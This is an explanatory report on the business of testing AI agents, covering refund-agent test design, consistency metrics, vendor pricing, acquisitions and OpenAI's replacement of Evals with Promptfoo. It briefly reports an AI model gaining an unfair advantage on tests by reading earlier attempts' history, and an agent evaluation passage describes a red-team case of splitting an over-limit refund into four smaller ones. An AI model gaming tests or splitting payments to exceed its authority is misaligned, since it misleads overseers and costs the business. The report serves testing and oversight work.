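# Commercial testing of AI agents: can vendors set safety standards, and can they survive free tools from model providers?

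## What is an agent evaluation, and who sells one?

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over several steps using tools, such as sending email or editing a database. An agent evaluation tests what the agent does on set tasks and scores the results against stated criteria. Companies run these tests before they release an agent, and again when they change its instructions or replace the AI model it runs on. Other companies sell them testing software, test sets and independent assessments.

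Some of these sellers want their tests to become a standard for AI agents, as SOC 2 reports are for security. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's security and related controls, and business customers often ask for one before signing a contract. But model makers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also supply test tools, often for free, and a vendor that loses its paying customers to a free tool may not last long enough to set a standard.

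### A refund agent before release

An online shop might want an agent to handle refunds. The agent can check a customer's identity, look up orders, read the refund policy, refund up to $100 and send a confirmation. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. Before release, the developers write 40 test cases, 30 ordinary and 10 hostile. That is a reasonable number for a first attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

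One ordinary case concerns a customer whose $54 water bottle arrived cracked. The case contains a copy of the shop's database with her order in it, a script for the customer that the agent cannot see, and the only correct change to the database, which is a $54 refund to the card she paid with. A second AI model plays the customer from the script, so the wording varies between runs but the correct result stays the same. The design follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark. In one of its harder cases, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only a return or an exchange. She wants to hear how much each would save her before she takes the better one. The agent passes only if returning the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages include both amounts.

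When the cracked-bottle case runs, the agent leaves a trace, the step-by-step log of its inputs, tool calls and outputs. A good run might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's message | Bottle cracked, refund wanted |
| 2 | Runs the identity check | Match |
| 3 | Looks up the order | $54, delivered six days ago |
| 4 | Looks up the refund policy | Full refund for damage within 30 days |
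| 5 | Asks the customer to confirm | She agrees |
| 6 | Issues a $54 refund to her card | Payment accepted |
| 7 | Sends the confirmation | Sent |

Graders then score the run. A code grader is a short program, which here checks that the database shows one refund of $54, that the identity check came before the payment, that no refund exceeded $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model grader is another AI model that reads the conversation and uses a list of questions to judge whether the agent showed some sympathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Most of these checks come from a refund example in Anthropic's guide.

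Grading by code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it fails any good solution that the code's author did not foresee. A model grader can assess open-ended conversation, but it costs more and can give the same transcript different grades, so developers have to check its grades against those of human experts. Human graders are the standard for comparison, but they are too slow and expensive for daily use. The choice of grader can decide the result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the customer, though an airline might agree with the failing grade.

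Developers must also choose whether to grade an agent's final result or the steps it took. Anthropic generally recommends grading the result, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody planned for. That is not enough for safety, because an agent can leave the database in the right state and still break the rules along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises, for instance, when an agent issues a return before the customer has confirmed it. Such a violation is visible in the trace, the log of the agent's decisions and tool calls, but not in the final database. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a tool that attaches scores to this log.

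The ten hostile cases are red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. In one, the simulated customer demands a $400 refund, says a supervisor has approved it and, when the agent refuses, asks for four refunds of $100 instead. The agent should leave the database unchanged. A code grader that checks only the size of each payment would pass an agent that issued all four refunds, so the grader has to add the payments up. This type of scenario is common. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for people who build agents, uses a refund over the allowed limit as its example of an agent acting beyond its authority. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends both ordinary evaluations, to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red-teaming, to probe it with abusive or unexpected inputs.

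Finally, somebody has to decide what result is good enough. Langfuse, which makes an open-source testing tool, describes one policy that blocks a release if any required case fails and another that blocks it if any case the approved version passed now fails. The shop combines them. All ten hostile cases must pass on each of five runs, and no ordinary case may do worse than it did in the pilot. Software can enforce such a rule. Braintrust, which also sells test tools, offers a step that blocks a code change when scores drop below the customer's threshold. Suppose the agent handles every ordinary case well but pays out the four refunds in one of the fifty hostile runs. The shop's rule blocks the release, but a shop in more of a hurry could have set the threshold at 95% and released the agent.

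### Why an agent is harder to test than an answer

An example in an introductory guide from OpenAI tests whether a model can label IT support tickets as Hardware, Software or Other. The correct label for a ticket about a monitor that won't turn on is "Hardware", and the grader checks whether the model's answer matches it. A wrong answer fails the check but has no other effect.

The refund agent takes seven steps, and if it opens the wrong order at the start, the shop pays the wrong sum even if every later step is correct. Its mistakes also move money, so the developers must test it on a copy of the database and restore that copy before each run. Careless resets can distort the scores. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested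 15 models on the verified airline cases of τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest ones broke the rules much less often.

The same agent, given the same case, may also pass today and fail tomorrow. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If a case passes four runs out of five, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only passes, so pass^3 is 40%. In general, the estimate for a case with c passes in n runs is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all cases. An older, more lenient measure, pass@k, is the chance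 that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same case, pass@3 is 100%. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but it doesn't suit a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't discard a mistaken refund.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, with ten repeats of each set-up. Scores from single runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. Scores on individual tasks can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another.

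Better models help somewhat. The strongest agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a narrower spread, solving 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% in all five attempts. But Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to mid-2026, found only small gains in overall reliability over two years of releases, and agents that could solve a task still often failed to repeat the success. A result such as "39 of 40 cases passed" is therefore of little use to the shop without the number of times each case ran. If the four-refund trick works one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and five independent runs will all miss it 59% of the time.

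### Who sells what

The shop's developers would probably start with a workflow tool, software that stores and runs the cases, keeps the traces and applies the graders. Braintrust sells a platform on which developers build test sets, define scorers, compare versions and block bad releases. LangChain's LangSmith scores agents before release and on live traffic, and lets developers turn a failure in a real trace into a permanent test case. Arize's *AI agent tracing and evaluation* describes the company's product as combining traces, which show what an agent did, with evaluations, which measure whether the agent was right. Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026, is an open-source tool for evaluation and red-teaming that works with models from many providers.

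A workflow tool tests a company's own agent. A company still choosing a model to build on can get a comparison from an independent benchmark publisher instead of running its own. Vals AI's *About Vals* describes benchmarks of the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, with private test sets so that providers cannot train their models on the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index made up of nine evaluations and also reports speed and cost, according to LayerLens' *"AI evaluation platform" now describes three different jobs*. LayerLens also argues that buyers discover too late that they need model scores, which is partly a sales pitch because it sells them. But it is right that when an agent gets worse, its developers need to know whether their own edit or a change in the provider's model caused it.

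Other evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or check the safeguards around them. They write more for model providers and governments than for shops. METR, a nonprofit, does this work with deep access to the labs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one such exercise, which lasted three weeks. Commercial firms sell model providers similar tests.

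Finally, certifiers sell a statement that the shop can show to others. AIUC works with audit firms to certify AI agents against a standard that AIUC wrote.

### From a test to a standard

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, it argued that companies need clear records of testing "to support oversight, governance, and accountability over time". A record serves that purpose only if someone outside the company can rely on it. The forty refund cases alone are not enough for that, because the shop wrote them, ran them and chose the pass mark.

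A standard is a published set of requirements, and it would take the last of those choices away from the shop. One requirement might be that an agent that can pay out money must withstand attempts to exceed its limit, on five runs of every case, before each release. Rabanser and colleagues suggest something similar for use inside companies, with minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, and they compare it with the certification of aircraft systems. The test is the shop's forty cases and their results. An audit is an outside party's examination of whether the shop meets the requirements. The auditor might read the evaluation record, which is the kept evidence of the test, and check that nobody deleted the cases that failed. LayerLens observes that a developer wants to see the steps of a run and a team lead wants a threshold, while an auditor needs a dated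 record of what ran and under which configuration. A certification is the formal statement that follows a successful audit or test.

An agent can pass a properly conducted audit and still be unsafe if the standard is weak. For example, an agent that pays the four refunds every time would pass a standard that only required the shop to have a testing policy. So it matters who writes the standard. Writing it is a separate job from selling a test tool or auditing, even when one company would like to do all three.

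The word "standard" also covers much looser things in this market. Vals AI calls its benchmarks "industry standards", by which it cannot mean that anyone must use them. A claim that a vendor is building standards-setting safety infrastructure could mean any of four things, and different evidence would bear out each one:

1. A common tool or format. Most people who test agents use the same software, or keep their traces in the same kind of file. Usage figures would show it, and so would rival products that read and write the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open format for logging what software does, is a candidate: Braintrust lists it among its integrations, and Arize builds its free tool on it.
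2. A cited benchmark. Buyers name a particular score when they choose a model or an agent, and model providers quote it when they launch one. Vals AI's description of itself belongs here.
3. A demanded certificate. Buyers or insurers ask for it by name and turn away sellers that lack it, as many business customers do with SOC 2.
4. A requirement in law. A statute, a regulation or a regulator's guidance refers to the test or the standard, so that a company which ignores it runs a legal risk.

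In each case, the standard must also concern safety. A benchmark of how well models do a banker's work could become the most quoted score in finance without testing whether an agent stays within its spending limit. Success in one sense also doesn't guarantee success in the others. Every developer could run Promptfoo without any customer asking to see the results. A legislature can also require companies to test their agents without adopting any vendor's method.

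## Is selling agent evaluation a good business?

A vendor has to stay in business long enough for others to adopt its tests, and the record so far is mixed. Companies were slow to buy evaluation software in 2024 and early 2025, and several well-known vendors have since sold themselves to larger firms. Yet by June 2026 Arena, which sells evaluations, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena sells largely to AI labs that want to improve their models, so its revenue is weak evidence that a shop would pay for proof that its refund agent is safe.

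### What customers pay for

Makers of workflow tools mostly charge a monthly subscription that rises with use. Atlan's *The 14 Best AI Agent Evaluation Platforms in 2026*, a survey by a company that sells data software, gives these entry prices as of August 2026:

| Tool | What the vendor charges for | Cheapest paid plan, per month |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Users, plus traces | $39 per user |
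| Braintrust | Data processed and scores run | $249 |
| Arize AX | Spans, the single steps in a trace | $50 |
| Langfuse | Its own unit, which counts traces, observations and scores | $199 |

All four also have a free plan, and the online shop with the refund agent might never need a paid one. If it runs all forty cases five times before a release, with seven checks on each run, it produces 1,400 scores. Braintrust's free plan includes 10,000, enough for seven such rounds. The bill grows if the shop also scores live conversations. At 500 conversations a day, the same seven checks would use up the free allowance within three days. So vendors have good reason to offer evaluation of agents in daily use as well as before release.

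Vendors also charge for keeping records. Braintrust's free plan stores data for 14 days and Arize AX's for 15, which is too short for a company that may have to show an auditor what it tested months earlier. Langfuse gives away most of its code but reserves audit logs and compliance reports for its enterprise edition.

Braintrust's $249 monthly plan brings in about $3,000 a year per customer, so a vendor would need about 3,300 customers on such a plan to take in $10 million a year. Most of these companies therefore pursue large customers, who negotiate their own contracts.

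Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley and runs a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. The resulting ranking of models is free to read, but since September 2025 Arena has also sold private evaluations to labs and large companies. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that the price depends on how many comparisons, votes and prompts the customer uses.

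A third kind of customer wants tests that experts write for its own line of work, which is the main business of Vals AI.

### How Vals AI turns free benchmarks into paid work

Vals AI publishes its model rankings for free but does not publish prices for its other services. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes negotiated contracts that combine a subscription with charges based on test volume. Customers get a private set of tests, each with a realistic input and a list of things that a correct answer must include or leave out. They can run the tests on a standard model or their own application, or upload answers for Vals AI to grade. A model grades the answers, and human reviewers take over when its confidence is low.

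Vals AI's free benchmarks attract paying customers. A bank might read in the press that one model leads the Vals AI finance ranking, then pay Vals AI to test the same models on the bank's own loan files. The bank's files and comments help Vals AI write better finance benchmarks, which attract more coverage and more banks. Model providers also publicize the company. In Krishnan (2026), *Series A*, its chief executive writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in the documents they publish with new models.

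Benchmarks of this kind are expensive to make because lawyers, bankers and doctors have to write them. Mercor, which supplies such experts to AI labs, charges $60 to $200 an hour. At those rates, a benchmark of 300 tasks that each took an expert four hours to write and check would cost between $72,000 and $240,000, not including the cost of running models on it. The expense also recurs, because benchmarks have to be replaced as models improve. Vals AI replaced one of its finance benchmarks in May 2026 when the scores no longer separated the models, according to its investors (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Investing in Vals*).

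A set of tests for one hospital's records may be useless to the next hospital, whereas ordinary software costs little to sell again. Sacra warns that much of Vals AI's revenue could remain custom, low-margin project work. However, the cost of building custom tests does protect the company from rivals without a network of experts.

Vals Smith, one of its newer products, needs much less of this labour. It turns finished changes in a customer's code into test tasks with hidden checks, so the customer's own programmers have already done most of the expert work. This suits software better than law, because a finished contract rarely comes with a test of whether it is right.

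Arena avoids the expense because its five million evaluators work for free. Their votes can show a lab which of two answers people prefer, but not whether a refund agent checked the customer's identity before issuing the refund.

### Revenue and investment

The most discouraging figures come from The Information's *Revenue Lags at AI Evaluation Startups* (2025), which looked at sales data from several vendors and found that corporate customers had been relatively slow to buy. Its main example was Weights & Biases, which sells tools for building AI models and applications. By December 2024 the company had $50 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions at the current rate). Only 2% of that, or about $1 million, came from its evaluation product, Weave. Weave had been on sale for less than a year, so its slow start may not have reflected long-term demand. But The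 Information also called revenue at other evaluation start-ups "modest".

LangChain was somewhat further along. A press report in July 2025 put its recurring revenue at $12 million to $16 million. When Fortune asked about this in October for *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (2025), a spokesperson replied that the figure was "low for where we are today". The company was not yet profitable, but it showed signs of growth. For example, LangChain said the number of traces LangSmith handled each month had risen twelvefold in a year.

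By 2026 the market as a whole was no longer clearly small. Arena's announcement, *LMArena Raises $150 Million* (2026), put its annualized revenue above $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it began selling evaluations. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported $100 million by June. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that Design Arena, a younger company, reached $60 million in July, mostly from contracts with AI labs. Vals AI announced in August that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but it did not give the 2025 figure, so its revenue could be $4 million or $40 million.

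These companies' revenue is less secure than subscription revenue. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledges that customers pay for what they consume, so a lab that runs fewer tests pays less. Sacra infers from the speed of Arena's growth that a few very large customers account for much of it. Yupp, which had a similar idea to Arena's, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

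Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgments for training models. Labs buy these judgments to improve their next models, so growth in that spending would not show that banks or insurers want evidence that agents are safe.

The 2026 evidence is thinner for the tools that ordinary companies use on their own agents. More than 7,000 organisations, including Toyota, Nvidia and Salesforce, now use LangChain's LangSmith, according to Dina (2026) in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*. But Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) notes that LangChain disclosed no revenue with that funding round. Even a total revenue figure would not show how much came from evaluation, since customers also use LangSmith to build and repair agents, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *AI agent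 tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*.

Investors have been far more eager to fund agent evaluation companies than customers were to buy from them in 2025. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion. Braintrust raised $80 million in February at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI* (2026). Vals AI raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million, and LangChain raised $300 million in November.

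These valuations depend on future sales. Arena's valuation in January was about 60 times its annualized revenue in December. LangChain's $1.25 billion valuation in October 2025 was 78 times the higher of its two reported revenue figures, and would still be 39 times revenue if the true figure were twice as high. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena, Braintrust and Vals AI, so it can do well even if some of them fail.

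LangChain's new $300 million gives it time, but less than one might expect, because the company plans to grow from 435 employees to 850 by the end of 2027. If we assume each employee costs $200,000 a year, the larger staff would cost $170 million a year. Without revenue, the $300 million would cover that for less than two years.

### Why so many vendors have sold themselves

Some vendors raised money, while others were sold. Atlan traced four of the sales below through the companies' statements and press reports. *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (Dina, 2026) reported the sale of Haize Labs, a red-teaming firm.

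| Vendor | Buyer | Date | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI | Closed May 2025 | Weave continues under CoreWeave |
| Humanloop | Anthropic, which took on the team | August 2025 | Closing; customers got a guide to moving elsewhere |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, a database company | Announced January 2026 | Continues, with the same open-source licence |
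| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Agreed March 2026 | Still an open-source tool |
| Galileo | Cisco | Announced April 2026, closed by May | Still on sale, but moving into Cisco's Splunk monitoring software |
| Haize Labs | Beacon, a holding company for software firms | Announced September 2026 | Team became Beacon's research group |

The list is probably incomplete. Gupta (2026), in *Everyone Bought AI Observability. Nobody Owns Agent Behavior*, counts eight independent companies sold in fourteen months. He leaves out Haize Labs but adds Statsig (bought by OpenAI), Helicone (bought by the software company Mintlify) and Velvet (bought by Arize). By his account, the larger deals preserved the products, while the smaller products went into maintenance mode within three months, which usually means repairs but no new features.

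Perhaps these companies sold because too few customers would pay for evaluation on its own. The 2025 revenue figures fit this explanation. So does the closure of Humanloop, since a buyer that valued its customers would presumably have kept them. Langfuse is more ambiguous. Gupta says it served 19 of the 50 largest American companies when it was sold, but an open-source tool can have many users who don't pay. The sale prices are also inconclusive. Reports put the price of Weights & Biases at $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion, but 98% of its recurring revenue in December 2024 came from products other than Weave. Beacon did not disclose what it paid for Haize Labs.

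Some buyers clearly wanted the staff. Anthropic hired Humanloop's three co-founders and about a dozen employees but did not take the product, according to press reports that Atlan cites. Haize Labs had worked for the leading AI labs and sold an evaluation platform to large companies. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, will now lead the AI system that Beacon is installing across the 45 software firms it owns.

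For Weights & Biases, Langfuse and Galileo, whose products survived, the better explanation is that evaluation fits inside a larger product. An evaluation begins with traces, which must be stored in a database. A company that already stores a customer's logs can add scoring to them, and the customer need not send sensitive records to another supplier. ClickHouse sells such a database, and its recurring revenue had passed $350 million by August 2026 as agent use grew, according to The Information's *Why Revenue Is Hopping at Data Observability Startups*. Cisco said it wanted Galileo to strengthen the agent monitoring it already sold through Splunk.

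The independent vendors are also moving toward selling evaluation as part of a broader product. Braintrust sells it together with monitoring, and LangSmith covers most of an agent's life cycle. Sacra sees this as a danger for Vals AI, because a company might use Vals AI's benchmarks to choose a model and then do all its daily testing in Braintrust, where its traces already are.

Weak demand may still have pushed some vendors to sell themselves, since a company with fast-growing revenue has less need of a buyer. A vendor can still have influence after a sale. Langfuse's software can spread under ClickHouse and become a common tool, although Humanloop's cannot. Gupta predicts that standalone companies in this field will be rare within a year, but investors have put $300 million into LangChain, betting that it will be an exception.

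### Why not test in-house?

The remaining vendors also compete with their customers' own engineers. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026), an opinion piece, calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator".

The argument for this view is that a company's tests define what its product should do. To write its tests, the refund shop has to decide whether the agent may bend the 30-day rule for a loyal customer, and how much sympathy is enough. An outside vendor cannot know the answers, and it doesn't have the shop's past mistakes to build new cases from. Good tests are also worth hiding from competitors, since they show what a company has learned about its customers. When a new model comes out, a company with such tests can quickly see whether to switch.

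Testing in-house can be cheap as well. Atlan built its own agent, Argus, to score the work of its people and its 19 AI agents. In one trial Argus judged forty sessions five times each, which took under an hour and cost $12, or six cents per judgment. But home-made tests are prone to errors, and Atlan made some. In the first summary, 20% of coding sessions used a certain feature; after the team fixed three mistakes, the figure was about 56%. Another scoring job ran for two days, wrote nothing and reported no problems.

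This argument applies more strongly to some vendors than to others. Sellers of workflow tools lose little, because a company that writes its own forty test cases may still pay for Braintrust's software to run them. Vendors that sell ready-made tests have more to lose. So do vendors that need to see a customer's private files, because, as Sacra notes, cautious companies may prefer to keep such data with the model provider they already use.

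The reply is that in-house tests do not persuade outsiders. If a start-up sells refund agents to hundreds of shops and advertises that its agent passed every test case on five runs, a shop cannot tell whether the start-up chose easy cases or deleted the ones that failed. Li and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz compare agent testing to credit ratings, company audits and UL's product safety tests, all of which arose because sellers knew more than buyers and had reason to exaggerate. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026) makes the same point about AI labs, each of which reports its results on "an exam it wrote and studied for". Both firms own part of Vals AI, so they profit if people believe this argument.

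They are right about the incentive, but buyers may still not pay for outside tests. A large bank can try the start-up's agent on its own cases before it signs, and may trust those results more than any outsider's. Outside tests are most useful to companies too small to run their own, and to buyers that must justify their choice to someone else, such as an insurer or a regulator. Sacra expects sellers of legal and financial AI tools to want outside results to help them sell, and Vals AI already offers reports on whole applications for this purpose.

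A company might run its own tests every day and pay for an outside test once a year or before a big sale. That gives the outside tester far less work than daily monitoring would, and these occasional tests will support a large business only if many customers refuse to buy without seeing the results.

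## Which evaluation tools do model providers give away?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all supply test tools alongside their models or cloud services. Some are open-source programs that anyone can download, and others run inside the provider's platform. "Free" usually means that the tool itself costs nothing, but the customer still pays for every model that runs during a test.

Free tools don't always last. In June 2026, OpenAI announced it would close Evals, its hosted testing product. It directed users to Promptfoo, an open-source tool it had agreed to buy less than three months earlier.

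### What each provider offers

| Provider | Tool | What it is for | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evals | Testing prompts, models and agents' traces | Hosted service, with a closing date of 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Evaluation and red-teaming of models and agents | Open-source program |
| Google | Evaluation in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Testing models and agents | Hosted service |
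| Amazon | strands-agents-evals | Testing agents before release | Open-source library |
| Amazon | Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations | Scoring agents in daily use | Hosted service |
| Microsoft | Foundry evaluations | Scoring models and agents | Hosted service |
| Microsoft | PyRIT | Red-teaming | Open-source toolkit |
| Anthropic | Evaluation tool in its developer console | Comparing prompts for Claude | Hosted service |

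Google's service comes with more than 20 ready-made metrics and evaluates agents from local development through live use, according to Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals*. A developer who already builds on Google can start testing with it without choosing and connecting another product.

Amazon splits the work between two tools. The refund shop could use the free library to run its forty cases before release, and the hosted service to score real conversations afterwards. HKU SPACE's *Evaluating AI Agents*, a guide to both tools, describes a release process that checks the agent's tool use, reasoning and output quality, and blocks a release when a score falls below a threshold. It also measures consistency with pass^k. These methods would work on any system, although the guide's ready-made code uses Amazon's services.

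Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, and developers can use it to attack other companies' models as well as Microsoft's. Anthropic's narrower tool, available since July 2024, lets customers run a prompt over a set of test cases and compare the results of two versions side by side. This helps them word the refund agent's instructions but doesn't show whether the agent pays the right customer. Promptfoo's project page lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, so if Anthropic still uses the tool, it is testing with software that a direct competitor owns.

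### What "free" covers

OpenAI expanded Evals in October 2025, and its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes the new features as "included with standard API model pricing". A developer's software calls a model through the API, and the provider bills for this by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Evals therefore had no subscription fee, but a developer testing the refund agent would still have paid for the agent's own model, the model that plays the customer and the model grader.

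If one run of one case used ten cents' worth of tokens, running the shop's 40 cases five times each would cost $20. Doing that every day would cost about $600 a month, more than twice the price of Braintrust's $249 plan. The shop would pay for those tokens whichever tool it used, so choosing the free tool would save it only the $249.

OpenAI paid for some tests of its rivals' models. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* lists Google and Anthropic among the providers, along with Together and Fireworks, which host other companies' models. OpenAI covered the cost up to a monthly limit, which ranged from $5 for the lowest eligible usage tier to $200 for the highest, and it planned to charge list prices later. Customers could also connect a model they hosted themselves.

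However, these outside models could not call tools during a test, so the free evaluation tool could properly test only agents built on OpenAI's own models. The shop could compare how politely Claude and GPT refuse a refund, but it could not test how an agent built on Claude looks up an order and makes a payment.

Promptfoo has no such limit. It runs on the developer's computer, and the developer opens an account with each model provider and pays it directly. Promptfoo advertises that "your prompts never leave your machine", which can be true only when the model also runs on the machine, because a hosted model has to receive a prompt to answer it.

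Promptfoo also has a paid edition for large companies. In September 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, it introduced a licence that charges these customers for the red-team tests they run, and it improved their audit logs. Like Langfuse, it gave away the testing and charged for some of the record-keeping.

### How OpenAI replaced its own tool

OpenAI launched Evals in 2024. Customers uploaded their test data and graders, and OpenAI's servers ran the tests, according to OpenAI's *Working with evals*. In October 2025, OpenAI added trace grading, automatic prompt improvement, a quicker way to build test sets, and the ability to test rivals' models.

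On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which companies create and run agents. OpenAI planned to add automated red-teaming to the platform to test for data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside a company's policy, such as the refund agent's four payments of $100. Frontier would also document the tests and track changes over time to help customers meet compliance demands.

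Promptfoo's red-team reports already gave each system a risk score from 0 to 10, based on the severity and likelihood of each problem, and suggested fixes. Promptfoo also matched its tests to published standards and risk lists, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the list of main threats to AI agents published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. When OpenAI bought Promptfoo, it gained a way to produce evidence for those standards, but no control over what they require.

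Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) noted that the companies did not disclose the terms of the deal. The reported prices appear to be valuations from earlier funding rounds. The deal was still subject to closing conditions in March, but by April Promptfoo described itself on its project page as "now part of OpenAI", so the purchase had evidently closed.

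OpenAI announced the end of Evals on 3 June, only eight months after expanding it, and gave customers 180 days' notice. Under the timetable in *Deprecations*, customers could change their tests until 31 October and could then only read them until 30 November, when the dashboard and the API were to shut down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster exit, but this promise does not cover tools. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, still describes the closure as scheduled, so it is not certain that OpenAI switched Evals off on 30 November.

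On the same day in June, OpenAI also announced the end of Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and of reusable prompts stored on its platform. It advised customers to move the prompts into their own code and to rebuild their agents with its programming kit or inside ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to have been giving up several hosted developer tools at once. It presumably still considered testing important, since it had just bought a testing company.

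### Moving the tests

Evals kept a customer's test cases, graders and results on OpenAI's servers. With Promptfoo, the customer defines each test in a file it can keep with the rest of its code, so OpenAI can't remove the test by closing a service. But someone has to write that file first, and OpenAI (2026) explains in its migration guide how to recreate each test by hand.

The guide seems to have once offered an easier route. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen asked where to find the button described in the guide for exporting a ready-to-run Promptfoo file. The only export available was a data file. Another participant explained that this file contains the results of a finished run but not enough information to rerun the test, and that some kinds of evaluation could not be exported to Promptfoo at all. This is only one user's experience, but the guide now covers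 just the manual method.

The refund shop could probably copy its forty cases in a day or so, but the graders are harder to move. OpenAI warns that text-similarity scores may differ in Promptfoo, and that customers should check a recreated model grader before they trust it to detect a decline. The shop's release rule requires every ordinary case to do at least as well as it did in the pilot. If the pilot was scored in Evals and the new run is scored by a slightly stricter grader in Promptfoo, a lower score could mean that the agent got worse or only that the grader changed.

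To find out, the shop has to apply the new grader to the pilot version of its agent. If it saved the pilot's conversations, it can grade those again. Otherwise it must rerun the old agent, and it may have little time to do so. OpenAI plans to remove several older models on 11 December, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A shop whose pilot ran on that GPT-5 would lose its test tool and its old model within two weeks of each other. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a small shop is unlikely to pay for that.

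Gonzales also warns that a test may never run. If a company's release software calls Evals automatically and treats the absence of a failure as a pass, it will approve the release even after the service has shut down. The shop can prevent this by requiring a dated result for each of its 200 runs and blocking the release if any are missing.

A certifier that had required customers to test their agents in Evals would have had a larger problem, because it would have had six months to choose another tool, rewrite its instructions and check that its pass marks still meant the same thing. Customers certified before the change would also have wanted to know whether they had to test again. A certifier can reduce this risk by specifying the cases, the number of runs and the grading rules and letting customers choose the software, but it would still have to check that different tools give comparable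 scores.

### Has Promptfoo stayed neutral?

Promptfoo was already popular when OpenAI bought it. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it, while the company had a staff of 23. They promised that the software would remain open source and would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI also said in its own announcement that it would continue the open-source project, but it made no promise about supporting other providers' models.

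Promptfoo appears to have kept both promises so far. It still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded a new version on 28 May 2026, the 411th since 2023, and further work on the code on 7 June. An outside copy of Promptfoo from August had the same licence and a history of 8,699 changes, compared with 8,187 in the original in April. Whoever made the copy may have added some of those changes.

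In April, the project page still listed Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock alongside OpenAI. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* gives a longer list, including Google, Mistral, Cohere, IBM and any model that customers connect themselves.

A long list of supported providers is only weak evidence of neutrality, because OpenAI could keep every rival on it and still favour its own models. For example, it could support new OpenAI models on the day they come out and add rivals' models later. Before OpenAI bought it, Promptfoo added Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the month all three were released. If Promptfoo started adding new Claude and Gemini models months late, it would still be open source and support many providers, but it would be much less useful to a shop choosing between models.

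The licence gives users some protection, because anyone could go on using and improving the existing versions even if OpenAI released future ones on stricter terms. But whoever took over the work would need to keep up with new models and new kinds of attack without Promptfoo's staff. OpenAI could also leave the free program much as it is and put the best new features only into Frontier, without breaking either promise.

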